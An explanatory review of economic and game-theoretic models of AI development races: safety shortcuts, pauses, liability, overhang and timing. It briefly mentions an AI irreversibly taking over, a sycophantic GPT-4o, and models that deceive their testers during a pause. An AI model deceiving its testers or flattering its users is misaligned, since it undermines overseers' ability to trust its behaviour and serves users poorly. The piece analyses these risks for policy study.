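More surprisingly, teams skip more precautions when all capabilities are public. The most capable team then wins, but the size of its lead limits how much safety it can choose. At an enmity of 1, a team that is 0.3 ahead can't choose a safety level above 0.3, or the second team could overtake it by dropping every precaution. Two random teams are a third of a point apart on average, which is why the risk in the first row is two-thirds. Teams that know nothing about capabilities can't tell whether the race is close, so they skip fewer precautions.

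This result doesn't mean secrecy is always safer. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that information about rivals has two opposing effects, because countries may learn that they are far apart or that they are close. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is enough to win.

Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that coming second is worth little. That might be true of a race to a technology that gives its owner lasting control over everyone else, but several AI companies now sell similar products. They also assume that every precaution slows development. Some precautions improve the product, such as checking that a training task doesn't reward cheating, so even a reckless company has a reason to take them. In their model, each team also chooses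 its safety level only once, so teams can't respond to what a rival does, make deals or build reputations.

### When developers can respond to each other

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates developers who repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe work. Unsafe developers move faster and avoid the cost of precautions, but they risk a setback that wipes out their gains. Some developers always work safely, some never do, and some start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Developers tend to switch to whichever of these strategies has been doing best.

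When the final prize is large and close, the outcome depends on how much speed a developer gains by cutting corners and how likely a setback is. Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast. If the chance of a setback is below about 33%, developers as a group do better if they all work unsafely, because the extra speed outweighs the losses. Above about 78%, unsafe developers fail so often that others stop copying them, and safe work spreads without regulation. Between these levels, developers would be better off if they all worked safely, but unsafe work spreads anyway. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps in this middle range, has no effect above it and can do harm below it.

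If the prize is a long way off, the gains from each round matter more than winning, and safe strategies do much better. Developers who believe a decisive breakthrough is only months away therefore have more reason to skip safety steps than developers who expect decades of ordinary competition.

The lower threshold is a poor guide to catastrophic risk, though. Under it, a 30% chance of ruin is acceptable in exchange for speed, which may be sensible for a company that can lose only its own business. Han and colleagues got the same results when the developers in the race shared the losses, but a catastrophe would also harm billions of people who had no chance of winning the prize.

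Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, studied races between two states, in which one starts ahead and both gradually learn how to use a new technology safely. Each state can wait, use a cautious version or use the most powerful version it can build. A state that is far behind usually waits, because it would probably lose even if it took risks. A trailing state is most dangerous when it is hostile and close enough to win by taking risks. If such a state catches up, the risk of a shared disaster falls, because it no longer needs to take those risks to compete. When the states are less hostile, a closer race increases the risk.

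Stafford and colleagues also found that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one of their examples, two states can agree not to use the most powerful version of a technology if each attempt has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, but both always use it if the chance is below about 17%. Lowering the chance per attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster. A big enough improvement would still help, because the technology would then be safe even if the states used it recklessly.

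### Releasing too early, or waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make companies hold back. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can either release an AI system now or test it privately and release it later. The firm that releases first wins more customers. But a release reveals whether the system is safe, and because the two firms use similar technology, each learns something from the other's release.

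If private tests are accurate, two competing firms have little to learn from an early release, but both may still rush to market for fear of losing customers. This is more likely when their systems are similar, because if one is safe, the other probably is too, and a firm that waited will have given up its share of a good market. In some cases, each firm would be content to wait if the other did, and rushes only because it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out".

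If private tests are poor, each firm may prefer to let the other risk an early release, and then learn from its mistakes. Fewer firms then release early than would maximise their combined profit, but this isn't necessarily bad for the public. Choi and colleagues find that it is generally best for neither firm to release early when a catastrophe would do great harm to society. They also assume that a firm can prevent any further harm by withdrawing an unsafe system, which isn't true of a model that people have already downloaded.

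### Could rivals slow down together?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join. "I think so," he replied. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and try to explain why agreement is so hard.

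In one model, two firms keep advancing until they decide to stop for good, and the danger comes only from advancing. If each firm can see at once that the other has stopped, both eventually stop, because the first to stop knows that its rival will notice and, once the technology is dangerous enough, will want to stop too. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the first to stop falls behind while the danger continues, so both may keep advancing until there is a disaster. They may also do so if each has too little trust that the other would ever stop.

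Better monitoring doesn't always help. When trust is moderate, a firm that can quickly detect a rival's decision may wait for the rival to stop first. If both firms wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when monitoring is even faster.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which two firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety knowledge advances at a steady pace, slower than the firms can advance their technology. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety knowledge, and more likely as the gap grows. Both firms care only about their profits, which a disaster would end.

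If the danger is low, the firms can't keep going slowly together, because either one gains by racing ahead. If it is high, constant racing isn't stable, because a firm would rather slow down for a while even if its rival doesn't. In between, the firms might do either, depending on what each expects of the other. In one numerical example from this middle range, two evenly matched firms that both slowed down would each expect to earn about 16% more than if they raced. But if a firm with a small lead slowed down and its rival never did, it could expect to earn about 1.5% less than if it kept racing, and that small loss is enough to prevent the much larger shared gain.

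Secrecy makes a promise to slow down harder to keep, because AI companies use their best models internally before the public sees them. A firm that has made such a promise could build a lead in private, and the longer it can hide that lead, the more it gains by cheating. In the middle range, Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing may survive only if rivals find out soon enough. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance of rivals' progress was safest, but the teams in their model choose only once and can't react to what they later learn. Information about a rival's progress can push such a team to take more risks, but it can also help firms keep an agreement over many years.

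*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. As more firms join, each puts more into speed and less into safety. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though AGI would, on average, do them more harm than good. Agreements are not the only possible remedy, since mergers, limits on resources and a cautious public developer can each reduce the danger in some circumstances. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI riskier depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number.

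### Warnings that rivals have reason to doubt

A company that finds something alarming in its own model could warn its competitors and hope everyone slows down, but they might suspect a trick. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, two AI companies each have private evidence about danger and decide whether to share it and whether to start a costly safety project. Because each is afraid of falling behind, both may demand so much evidence that even a compelling warning doesn't persuade them to act. If a company shares only its most frightening evidence, rivals trust it less. A warning is most credible when rivals are nearly able to check it themselves.

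A warning can also reveal how far ahead its sender is, because a company has to build a dangerous capability, or come close, before it can describe one. A rival may respond by investing sooner. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) analyses this possibility and still finds that warnings reduce the risk of an accident if the sender's only motive is to prevent a shared accident. Such a sender would stay silent if it expected the harm from its rival speeding up to outweigh the benefit of the warning. The finding is less reassuring when a company also gains publicity or government favour from its warnings.

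### An experiment with people in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid volunteers to play a simple version of these races. They recruited 471 people online, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Each participant ran an imaginary technology company against one other person. In every round, both chose either Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

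Unsafe also paid more in each round. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If the two players chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. But at the end, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything.

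The table shows what two players could expect to earn if both always made the same choice, alongside what participants did after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Expected units each, both always Safe | Expected units each, both always Unsafe | Actual share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56.4% |

At a maximum risk of 90%, two people who always chose Safe would have earned more than eight times as much as two who always chose Unsafe. Participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time. This may have been reasonable if they distrusted their rival, because against someone who always chose Unsafe, a player could expect 6.8 units from always choosing Unsafe but only 5.4 from always choosing Safe.

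Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a person's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. They added the 10% group after seeing how the first participants behaved. People in that group chose Unsafe somewhat more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusted for age, sex, attitude to risk and nationality. In the 10% group, 69% of participants came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

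The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that participants tended to choose Unsafe after their rival did. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later.

The evidence that falling behind made people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed analysis, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often when both had just played Safe, but this result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out each person's first move. In the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, the rival's last move and the player's position in the race both narrowly missed significance. These results are also associations, so they don't prove that one player's move caused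 the other's.

The game's rules may partly explain any effect of falling behind. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who was behind risked little by choosing Unsafe, because those choices did no damage if the player still lost. An AI company that is behind can still cause a catastrophe, because its model doesn't have to be the best in the world to help someone make a weapon.

Players in the experiment also risked only their own winnings, while a company that skips a safety check can endanger people who never agreed to it. The company bears only part of that harm, so it has less reason to be careful than the players did. The experiment may therefore understate the temptation to cut corners. In other respects it may overstate that temptation, because the players were strangers with a few pounds at stake and no staff, regulators or customers to answer to.

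The experiment can't show whether competition itself made people act less safely, because every participant had a rival and no comparison group faced the same choices and risks alone. AI models can't easily stand in for human players either. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), leading language models played the same game, and their strategies were more extreme and less varied than people's.

### What rewards a careful developer?

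Companies have commercial reasons to be careful that most race models leave out, such as liability, the legal duty to pay for harm. Suppose that, in the two-team example from Armstrong and colleagues, a team that causes a disaster also has to pay a penalty worth half the prize. Each team would then choose a safety level of about 0.83 instead of 0.5, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to 17%.

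The penalty doesn't have to cover all the harm to give a company the right incentive, because the company doesn't receive all the benefit of its product either. According to Choi and colleagues, the share of the harm a company pays for should match its share of the benefit. If customers gain twice as much from a product as the company earns, the company should be liable for a third of the harm. This aligns the firms' collective interests with the public's, but each firm may still rush to beat the other, so Choi and colleagues see a case for regulating releases directly.

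Liability works best for accidents a company can afford to pay for. A company can't lose more than it owns, so a disaster that costs a hundred times its value is no worse for its shareholders than one that bankrupts it. After a permanent loss of human control, there might be no court to hear the case. The threat of lawsuits over small accidents would still help if the same precautions also prevent large ones, as better monitoring of AI agents probably would.

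Customers can reward safety too. A bank doesn't want an AI agent that leaks its data or deletes its files, so a developer can earn money by preventing those failures. But customers mostly reward what they notice, and the users who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025 liked it. A bank also has little reason to pay more for a model that is less useful to terrorists, since nearly all the benefit goes to other people.

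A good reputation helps a company attract customers and staff. Because a public failure can damage that reputation, the company has a reason to avoid failures, but also a reason to hide them. Boeing had an interest in being known for safe aircraft, yet its managers still played down the flight-control software MCAS. Reputation gives a company a stronger reason to be safe when outsiders can check its claims before anything goes wrong.

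Amodei hopes that competition can improve safety through a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good practice, customers and employees come to expect it, and rivals have to follow. There is some evidence for this. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within eight months. There may have been a similar effect in the experiment, where participants were more likely to switch to Safe after their rival had chosen it.

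But companies seem more willing to copy precautions that barely slow them down, such as publishing a framework, than ones that could lose them the lead, such as pausing. All three companies have since weakened or dropped their promises to pause even if their competitors don't.

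## Does faster progress raise the total risk, or only bring it forward?

Competition can make every AI developer go faster, but greater speed does not necessarily raise the total risk. If a powerful model would be exactly as dangerous in 2028 as in 2031, developing it sooner brings the danger forward without adding to it. Economists and philosophers have modelled the effect of speed and reached opposite conclusions, mainly because they make different assumptions about where the danger comes from and how people learn to reduce it.

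### Danger that builds up with time or with progress

Hazard is the rate, per month, at which a catastrophe occurs if it has not occurred yet. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year. The chance of a catastrophe in that year is slightly lower, about 11%, because it can happen only once. The general formula is

chance of catastrophe = 1 − exp(−*H*)

where *H* is the hazard added up over the whole period.

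The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of hazard in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State hazard comes from having a technology at all, and it builds up with time, like the risk of an asteroid strike, an example from *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022). A model that could help someone build a biological weapon, for instance, is a danger for as long as people can use it. Step hazard comes from moving to a more capable model whose properties nobody knows yet. It builds up with the capability gained, however long the gain takes.

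Neither hazard by itself is a reason to slow down. A developer that takes twice as long over a dangerous stage doubles the state hazard and leaves the step hazard the same. Slowing down helps only if researchers use the extra time to learn more about making models safe.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, combines all three in one equation:

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *dF/dt*] × exp(−*S*)

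Here *F* is the capability of the best models, on a scale from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. *h*(*F*) is the state hazard per month at that capability. *dF/dt* is how fast capability is rising, and *k*(*F*) is the danger per unit of capability gained, so their product is the step hazard per month. *S* is safety knowledge, and exp(−*S*) is the share of the hazard that remains once developers apply it.

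In Gan's main scenario, *S* grows by 0.086 a month, so a year of learning reduces the hazard to about 36% of its original level. If developers pause, *dF/dt* falls to zero and the step hazard disappears, but existing models still pose a state hazard, which shrinks as knowledge grows.

### A worked example

In this illustrative example, only the figure of 0.086 comes from Gan. Suppose AI passes through one dangerous stage, with a state hazard of 0.1 a month before safety knowledge reduces it. Fast developers enter the stage in month 6 and leave in month 9. Slow developers work at half the speed, so they enter in month 12 and leave in month 18.

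With state hazard alone, the chance of catastrophe is about 14.6% on the fast path and 15.4% on the slow one. Developers on the slow path know more about safety, but they spend twice as long in danger, which slightly outweighs the benefit of that knowledge.

Adding a step hazard that totals 0.2, spread evenly over the stage, makes the chance of catastrophe about 23.1% on the fast path and 20.0% on the slow one. The slow path is safer because its developers know more when they take the same risky steps.

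The next table shows what happens if safety knowledge grows at other rates.

| Growth of safety knowledge per month | State hazard only: fast | State hazard only: slow | Both hazards: fast | Both hazards: slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.9% | 45.1% | 39.3% | 55.1% |
| 0.043 | 19.5% | 27.1% | 30.4% | 34.4% |
| 0.086 | 14.6% | 15.4% | 23.1% | 20.0% |
| 0.172 | 8.0% | 4.6% | 13.0% | 6.1% |

Slowing down is much worse if researchers learn nothing, but it cuts the risk by around half if they learn twice as fast as Gan assumes. With state hazard alone, the slow path becomes safer once knowledge grows by more than about 0.094 a month. With both hazards, the threshold is about 0.063. Whether faster progress raises the total risk therefore depends on how fast safety knowledge grows and which hazard dominates, and nobody has measured either for AI.

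The example also assumes that researchers learn at the same monthly rate however fast developers go. But some safety problems may appear only in more capable models, which researchers can't study before they exist. If learning depended entirely on capability, halving the speed of development would also halve the learning rate, from 0.086 to 0.043. With both hazards, the risk would then be 23.1% on the fast path and 34.4% on the slow path, so slowing down would do considerable harm.

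### Three companies in Gan's model

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses the equation to estimate how much danger a race adds. In the model, three companies each divide their computing power between customers, safety research and capability research, with safety fixed at 5%. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a company's odds of winning a commercial prize against that rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any company destroys all three, but each considers only its own losses.

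Under these assumptions, a racing company accepts another month of delay only if that month would cut the total hazard by at least 0.083. If the three companies chose one pace to maximise their combined profits, they would accept the delay for a cut of 0.0025. Most of the difference arises because a company can improve its chance of winning the prize by speeding up alone, but no company's chance improves if all three speed up together.

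Gan calls the jointly chosen pace a "common rule" when it binds every company. The table compares this rule with several kinds of race.

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Time from *F* = 0 to *F* = 1 | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
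| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A research share of 0.06% is close to a complete stop. The companies still finish in under six years because Gan assumes their computing power doubles every six months, which makes it almost 3,000 times as large by the end. For the same reason, halving capability research from 50% to 25% delays arrival by only about four months.

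Giving more computing power to safety helps, but much less than slowing down. If every company gives 25% of its computing power to safety and the race continues, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. The companies respond to the lower danger by raising capability research to the remaining 75%, which offsets some of the benefit. If they give the same 25% to safety and also follow a common rule on speed, the chance is 4.1%.

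One careful company can do much less alone. If it adopts the common rule's pace, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is 18 percentage points lower than in the full race. That reduction is only about 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three companies. It also depends partly on how the rivals respond. If the prize were smaller compared with the rest of each company's value, the rivals might react to a little restraint by speeding up.

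Gan also finds that the companies would slow to the common rule's pace if each published every capability finding immediately. No company could then get ahead, and each company's research would affect everyone's progress and danger equally. In practice, companies publish findings late and keep some private. The model also doesn't account for foreign rivals reading what is published.

Six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, promising internal safety controls and outside audits. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each company still gains as much as before by going faster. The audits could lower the risk without slowing the race, but Gan's model doesn't measure how well they work.

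### How far to trust these numbers

Gan's percentages describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Four of the main inputs come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which proposes ways for the US government to limit the speed of AI development. The group supposes that three companies would need a year and a half at full speed, with a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over, and that strict regulation could cut that chance to around 40%. It offers these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed and the difficulty of making AI safe.

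The growth rate of safety knowledge, which matters most to the result, has an even weaker basis. Gan chose 0.086 because, at that rate, a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. But AI Futures Project gave the 40% figure for a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, not for a 12-month pause.

The common rule's low risk also depends on researchers continuing to learn at that rate for almost six years. By month 69, safety knowledge would have cut the hazard nearly 400-fold, compared with about fivefold by month 18. If researchers solved the easy problems first and then got stuck, slowing down would help much less. Gan finds that if researchers learned nothing, companies would not slow down at all, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

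The direction of the result depends less on Gan's assumptions than its size does. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a common rule still lowers that chance, to 3.8%. Doubling the full-speed period to 36 months makes little difference.

The model doesn't work for some other inputs. Gan sets the importance of winning early so that racing companies choose to use 50% of their computing power for capability research. No setting produces that choice if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, or if state hazard makes up more than about 79% of the danger. A short race may still be dangerous, because companies with a 9-month or 12-month full-speed period use 95% of their computing power for capability research if the prize depends on speed as much as in the main scenario.

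The 11.8% limit is more problematic, because Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers typically put the risk at 5% to 10%. Those estimates aren't conditional on a full-speed race, though, so the model should probably use a higher one.

The model also makes simplifications that could change the answer. Each company picks one research share and keeps it for the whole period, so it can't slow down when it sees danger ahead. Gan leaves out both the benefits to customers and the harm to people outside the companies. He also assumes that the danger ends when AI surpasses human scientists, perhaps because an AI still under control could help make its successors safe. If the danger continued past that point, the companies would only have postponed some of the risk he counts as avoided.

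### Could faster growth make the future safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that speeding up technology in general usually makes long-term survival more likely. They first consider only state hazard, the ongoing risk of catastrophe, and assume that the level of technology determines it. If technology never brings this hazard down towards zero, a catastrophe will eventually happen however fast progress is. If technology does bring it down, faster progress gets humanity through the dangerous levels sooner. In either case, faster progress can't raise the total risk, and stopping permanently at a dangerous level makes catastrophe certain eventually.

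The gain from going faster may be modest. In one simulation, the risk of catastrophe is about 0.1% a year today and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

In a second version, later technology is always more dangerous if nobody acts, but growth also makes people richer. As they get richer, extra income matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety. Risk first rises and then falls, and faster growth brings the safer period sooner. This result holds only if the value of extra income falls quickly enough and governments choose sensible policies.

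The answer depends on whether safety advances along with technology or wealth. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of long-term survival falls from a positive number to zero. Gan's model also puts safety on its own schedule, which largely explains why he reaches the opposite conclusion to their main result. That result is for an acceleration of all technology together, so it doesn't support speeding up AI alone while safety research stays at its old pace.

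For step hazard, which they treat separately, the answer depends on how much the hazard rises with speed. Suppose developers double their speed, which halves the time they need. If the monthly hazard also doubles, the total stays the same. If it rises by a factor of 2.8, perhaps because staff must examine several unfamiliar models at once, the total rises by about 40%. If it rises by a factor of only 1.4, the total falls by about 30%. In Gan's equation the monthly hazard doubles when speed doubles, so speed affects the total step hazard only by changing how much people know when they take each step.

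Good policy can make faster progress safer even when the hazard more than doubles, because governments may put more effort into safety as the danger grows. But this relies on safety measures that cover many risks at once. Testing a city's wastewater for new diseases helps protect against leaks from all its laboratories, whereas protective equipment has to be supplied to each one. Checks on AI models are often more like the equipment, since a new model usually needs new tests.

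In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth increases both wealth and safety. This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it doesn't show whether AI is already moving faster than the safest rate.

### When is the risk worth taking?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for higher incomes, rather than which speed is safest. In his simplest model, AI raises incomes by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use, and society decides how many years to use it.

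Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times the average person's yearly consumption. That multiple rises as people get richer. They should keep using AI until the multiple reaches ten, which here is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

How long people should use AI depends on how quickly extra income loses its value to them. If each doubling of income is worth the same to them, they should use AI for 40 years, which would raise their incomes 55-fold and carry about a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster, at a rate many economists consider realistic, they should stop after four and a half years, with incomes up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, the limit falls to five, which is below today's value of six, so they should stop at once.

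Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up". The results also change if AI helps people live much longer, because longer lives compensate for the risk of death more directly than higher incomes do. Large risks can then be acceptable even to people who care little about getting richer.

These results don't directly show whether faster progress adds risk. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, Jones implicitly assumes that doubling the speed of progress doubles the annual risk but halves the time needed to reach a given level of technology, so the total risk of getting there stays the same. In this model, society controls the total risk by choosing the level of technology at which to stop.

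### Bostrom on the best time to launch

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the argument about longer lives much further, considering only the interests of people alive today. He assumes they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. With it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for an average of about 1,400 more years. If the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never, launching it raises their life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%.

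People could also wait while researchers make it safer. Bostrom's formula for the best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the chance of disaster if they launch today and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*₀, which is 1/40, and *m*₁, which is 1/1,400. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, they should launch at once.

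For a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best time to launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | at once | 50% |
| 10% | after 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | after 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | after 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The longest delays are justified when safety work progresses at a moderate pace, since waiting isn't worth it if the work achieves almost nothing and needn't last long if the work is very fast. Even then, people should launch the AI while the risk is still far above what they would accept from a medicine or an aircraft, because about 170,000 people die every day that they wait.

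This result comes from counting only existing people. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from living, but the analysis gives that loss no weight. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that very long delays could be worthwhile for someone who counted future people and wanted to lower the risk of extinction. According to the note that opens the online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he had planned to cover that view here too but left it for later work. In a comment on the post, he added that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach.

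In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls it "abhorrent" to argue for faster AI development in the present circumstances.

Bostrom analyzes when to accept a risk, so his work doesn't show that moving faster lowers that risk. In his basic model, waiting always reduces the chance of disaster at launch. Someone who wanted only to prevent an AI catastrophe would wait as long as safety work kept helping.

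### When extra time is most valuable

In the earlier worked example, slow developers took longer over everything. Suppose they instead waited until month 12 and then went through the dangerous stage at full speed, leaving it in month 15. With both hazards included, the chance of catastrophe would be about 14.5%, lower than on either of the other paths, because they would gain the extra knowledge without spending longer in the dangerous stage. This assumes that waiting is safe and that researchers can learn as much before the stage as during it.

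Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. He supposes that progress would be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and then slower. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly towards the capability and then, in many of his scenarios, to pause for a few months or years before full use.

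AI Futures Project, which wants to minimise the risk of extinction and similar disasters, also thinks that extra time is most valuable late in development. It criticises rules that hold research to a fixed share of computing power, because most of the delay from such rules comes while AI is still relatively weak. Gan's common rule has this problem. In his full-speed scenario, AI takes 15 of the 18 months to reach the halfway point in capability, and three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

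A late pause would still face the problems described earlier, such as harm during testing and models that deceive their testers. Bostrom's estimate of rapid learning is also an assumption unsupported by measurements.

Bostrom also considers how safety tests should affect the length of a pause. In this version, developers don't know how dangerous their system is. They run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, and the chance of failing equals the remaining risk. A system with a 10% chance of causing disaster would pass nine times out of ten. Even these crude tests improve the expected outcome compared with a fixed delay, because developers launch sooner when a system keeps passing and wait longer when it keeps failing.

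## Could slowing down make things more dangerous?

Many opponents of an AI pause worry about catastrophe as much as its supporters do. They think that people would waste the extra time, or that a pause would create a larger danger than the one it removed. Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) collects most of their arguments.

### Computing power that builds up during a pause

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang, roughly, as a situation in which developers could quickly make their systems much more capable if they were free to, especially by training with more computing power. A pause can create an overhang because chips keep improving while developers aren't allowed to use them to train bigger models.

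Belrose assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, developers could buy 16 times as much for the same money after a ten-year pause. If governments then ended the pause all at once, AI might leap to a level researchers had no chance to approach gradually. Belrose thinks almost all of the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden jumps like this, because people can't correct mistakes in a system that is far ahead of them.

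A short pause would build up much less. At Belrose's rate, computing power per dollar grows by about 15% in six months and 2.3-fold in three years. A commenter on a LessWrong post about overhang got a 64-fold increase in three years by assuming three new generations of graphics cards, each four times as good as the last. Companies also buy more chips every year, which neither estimate includes, but they would probably buy fewer if they couldn't use them to train larger models.

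AI Impacts asks whether a developer would catch up with its old trend after a pause or only resume its old rate of progress. If it only resumed its old rate, there would be no jump. Heninger (2023), in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, looked for rapid catch-up in other technologies and found none. That is some evidence against a jump, although governments seldom ban a technology completely and then lift the ban, so there are few comparable cases.

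Even if developers caught up fully after a pause, they would only reach the capability they would have had by that date anyway. The LessWrong post *Against "argument from overhang risk"* therefore argues that critics of a pause have to show not just a rebound, but one so fast that researchers would know less about alignment at the same level of capability than they would have without the pause.

In the worked example from the previous section, fast developers went through the dangerous stage between months 6 and 9, with a 23.1% chance of catastrophe. Suppose a six-month pause delays them until month 12, and the saved-up hardware then lets them finish in half the time. If researchers keep learning at the usual rate during the pause, this jump in speed would have to make the steps about 3.2 times as dangerous in total before the pause did more harm than good. If they learn nothing during the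 pause, 1.6 times would be enough.

Governments can also design a limit to reduce the overhang. If they lifted a two-year pause gradually over the next two years, the hardware developers could use would improve by about 74% a year instead of the usual 32%, again at Belrose's rate. That increase would be fast but not sudden. Belrose accepts that a gradual end would help but doubts that politicians would manage one.

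A limit can cover computing power itself. In *Press Play To Continue*, Anton Leicht (2026) opposes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would stop the construction of data centres. Such a ban would leave much less unused hardware in the United States than a ban on training alone. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was willing to accept some overhang. In *We're not ready*, he favoured, with very low confidence, a ban on larger models even if it did nothing to slow hardware, because it would signal to other countries how serious the threat was.

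The overhang argument is strong against a long training ban that does not restrict chips and ends suddenly, but weak against a brief pause or a steady limit on growth. Better evidence would come from observing whether companies keep buying chips during a slowdown and how quickly their models improve afterward.

### If only the careful slow down

Leicht objects to a pause mainly because he thinks it would move AI development instead of stopping it. If only the United States paused, he argues, the chips, money and talent would eventually move elsewhere, probably beyond the reach of democratic governments. A treaty could prevent this, but if even one country refused to sign, the industry could move there. The same thing can happen between companies within one country, which is why a lone careful developer achieved only about a quarter of the possible benefit in Gan's model.

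Leopold Aschenbrenner, who co-wrote the growth model described earlier, used this worry to argue for going faster on safety grounds. In 2024 he wrote that if the United States had a "healthy lead", it could use part of that lead to work on alignment at the most dangerous moment. A country that is only just ahead would risk losing its lead if it stopped for safety checks.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reply to advocates of racing using the advocates' own standard, a country's self-interest. They compare the advocates' view of two countries' payoffs with their own final estimates.

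| What the two countries do | Payoffs according to advocates of racing | Payoffs according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 5 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

In the advocates' version, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, but in the other version each country does best by copying its rival. With these numbers, a country there should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that only the order of the payoffs matters.

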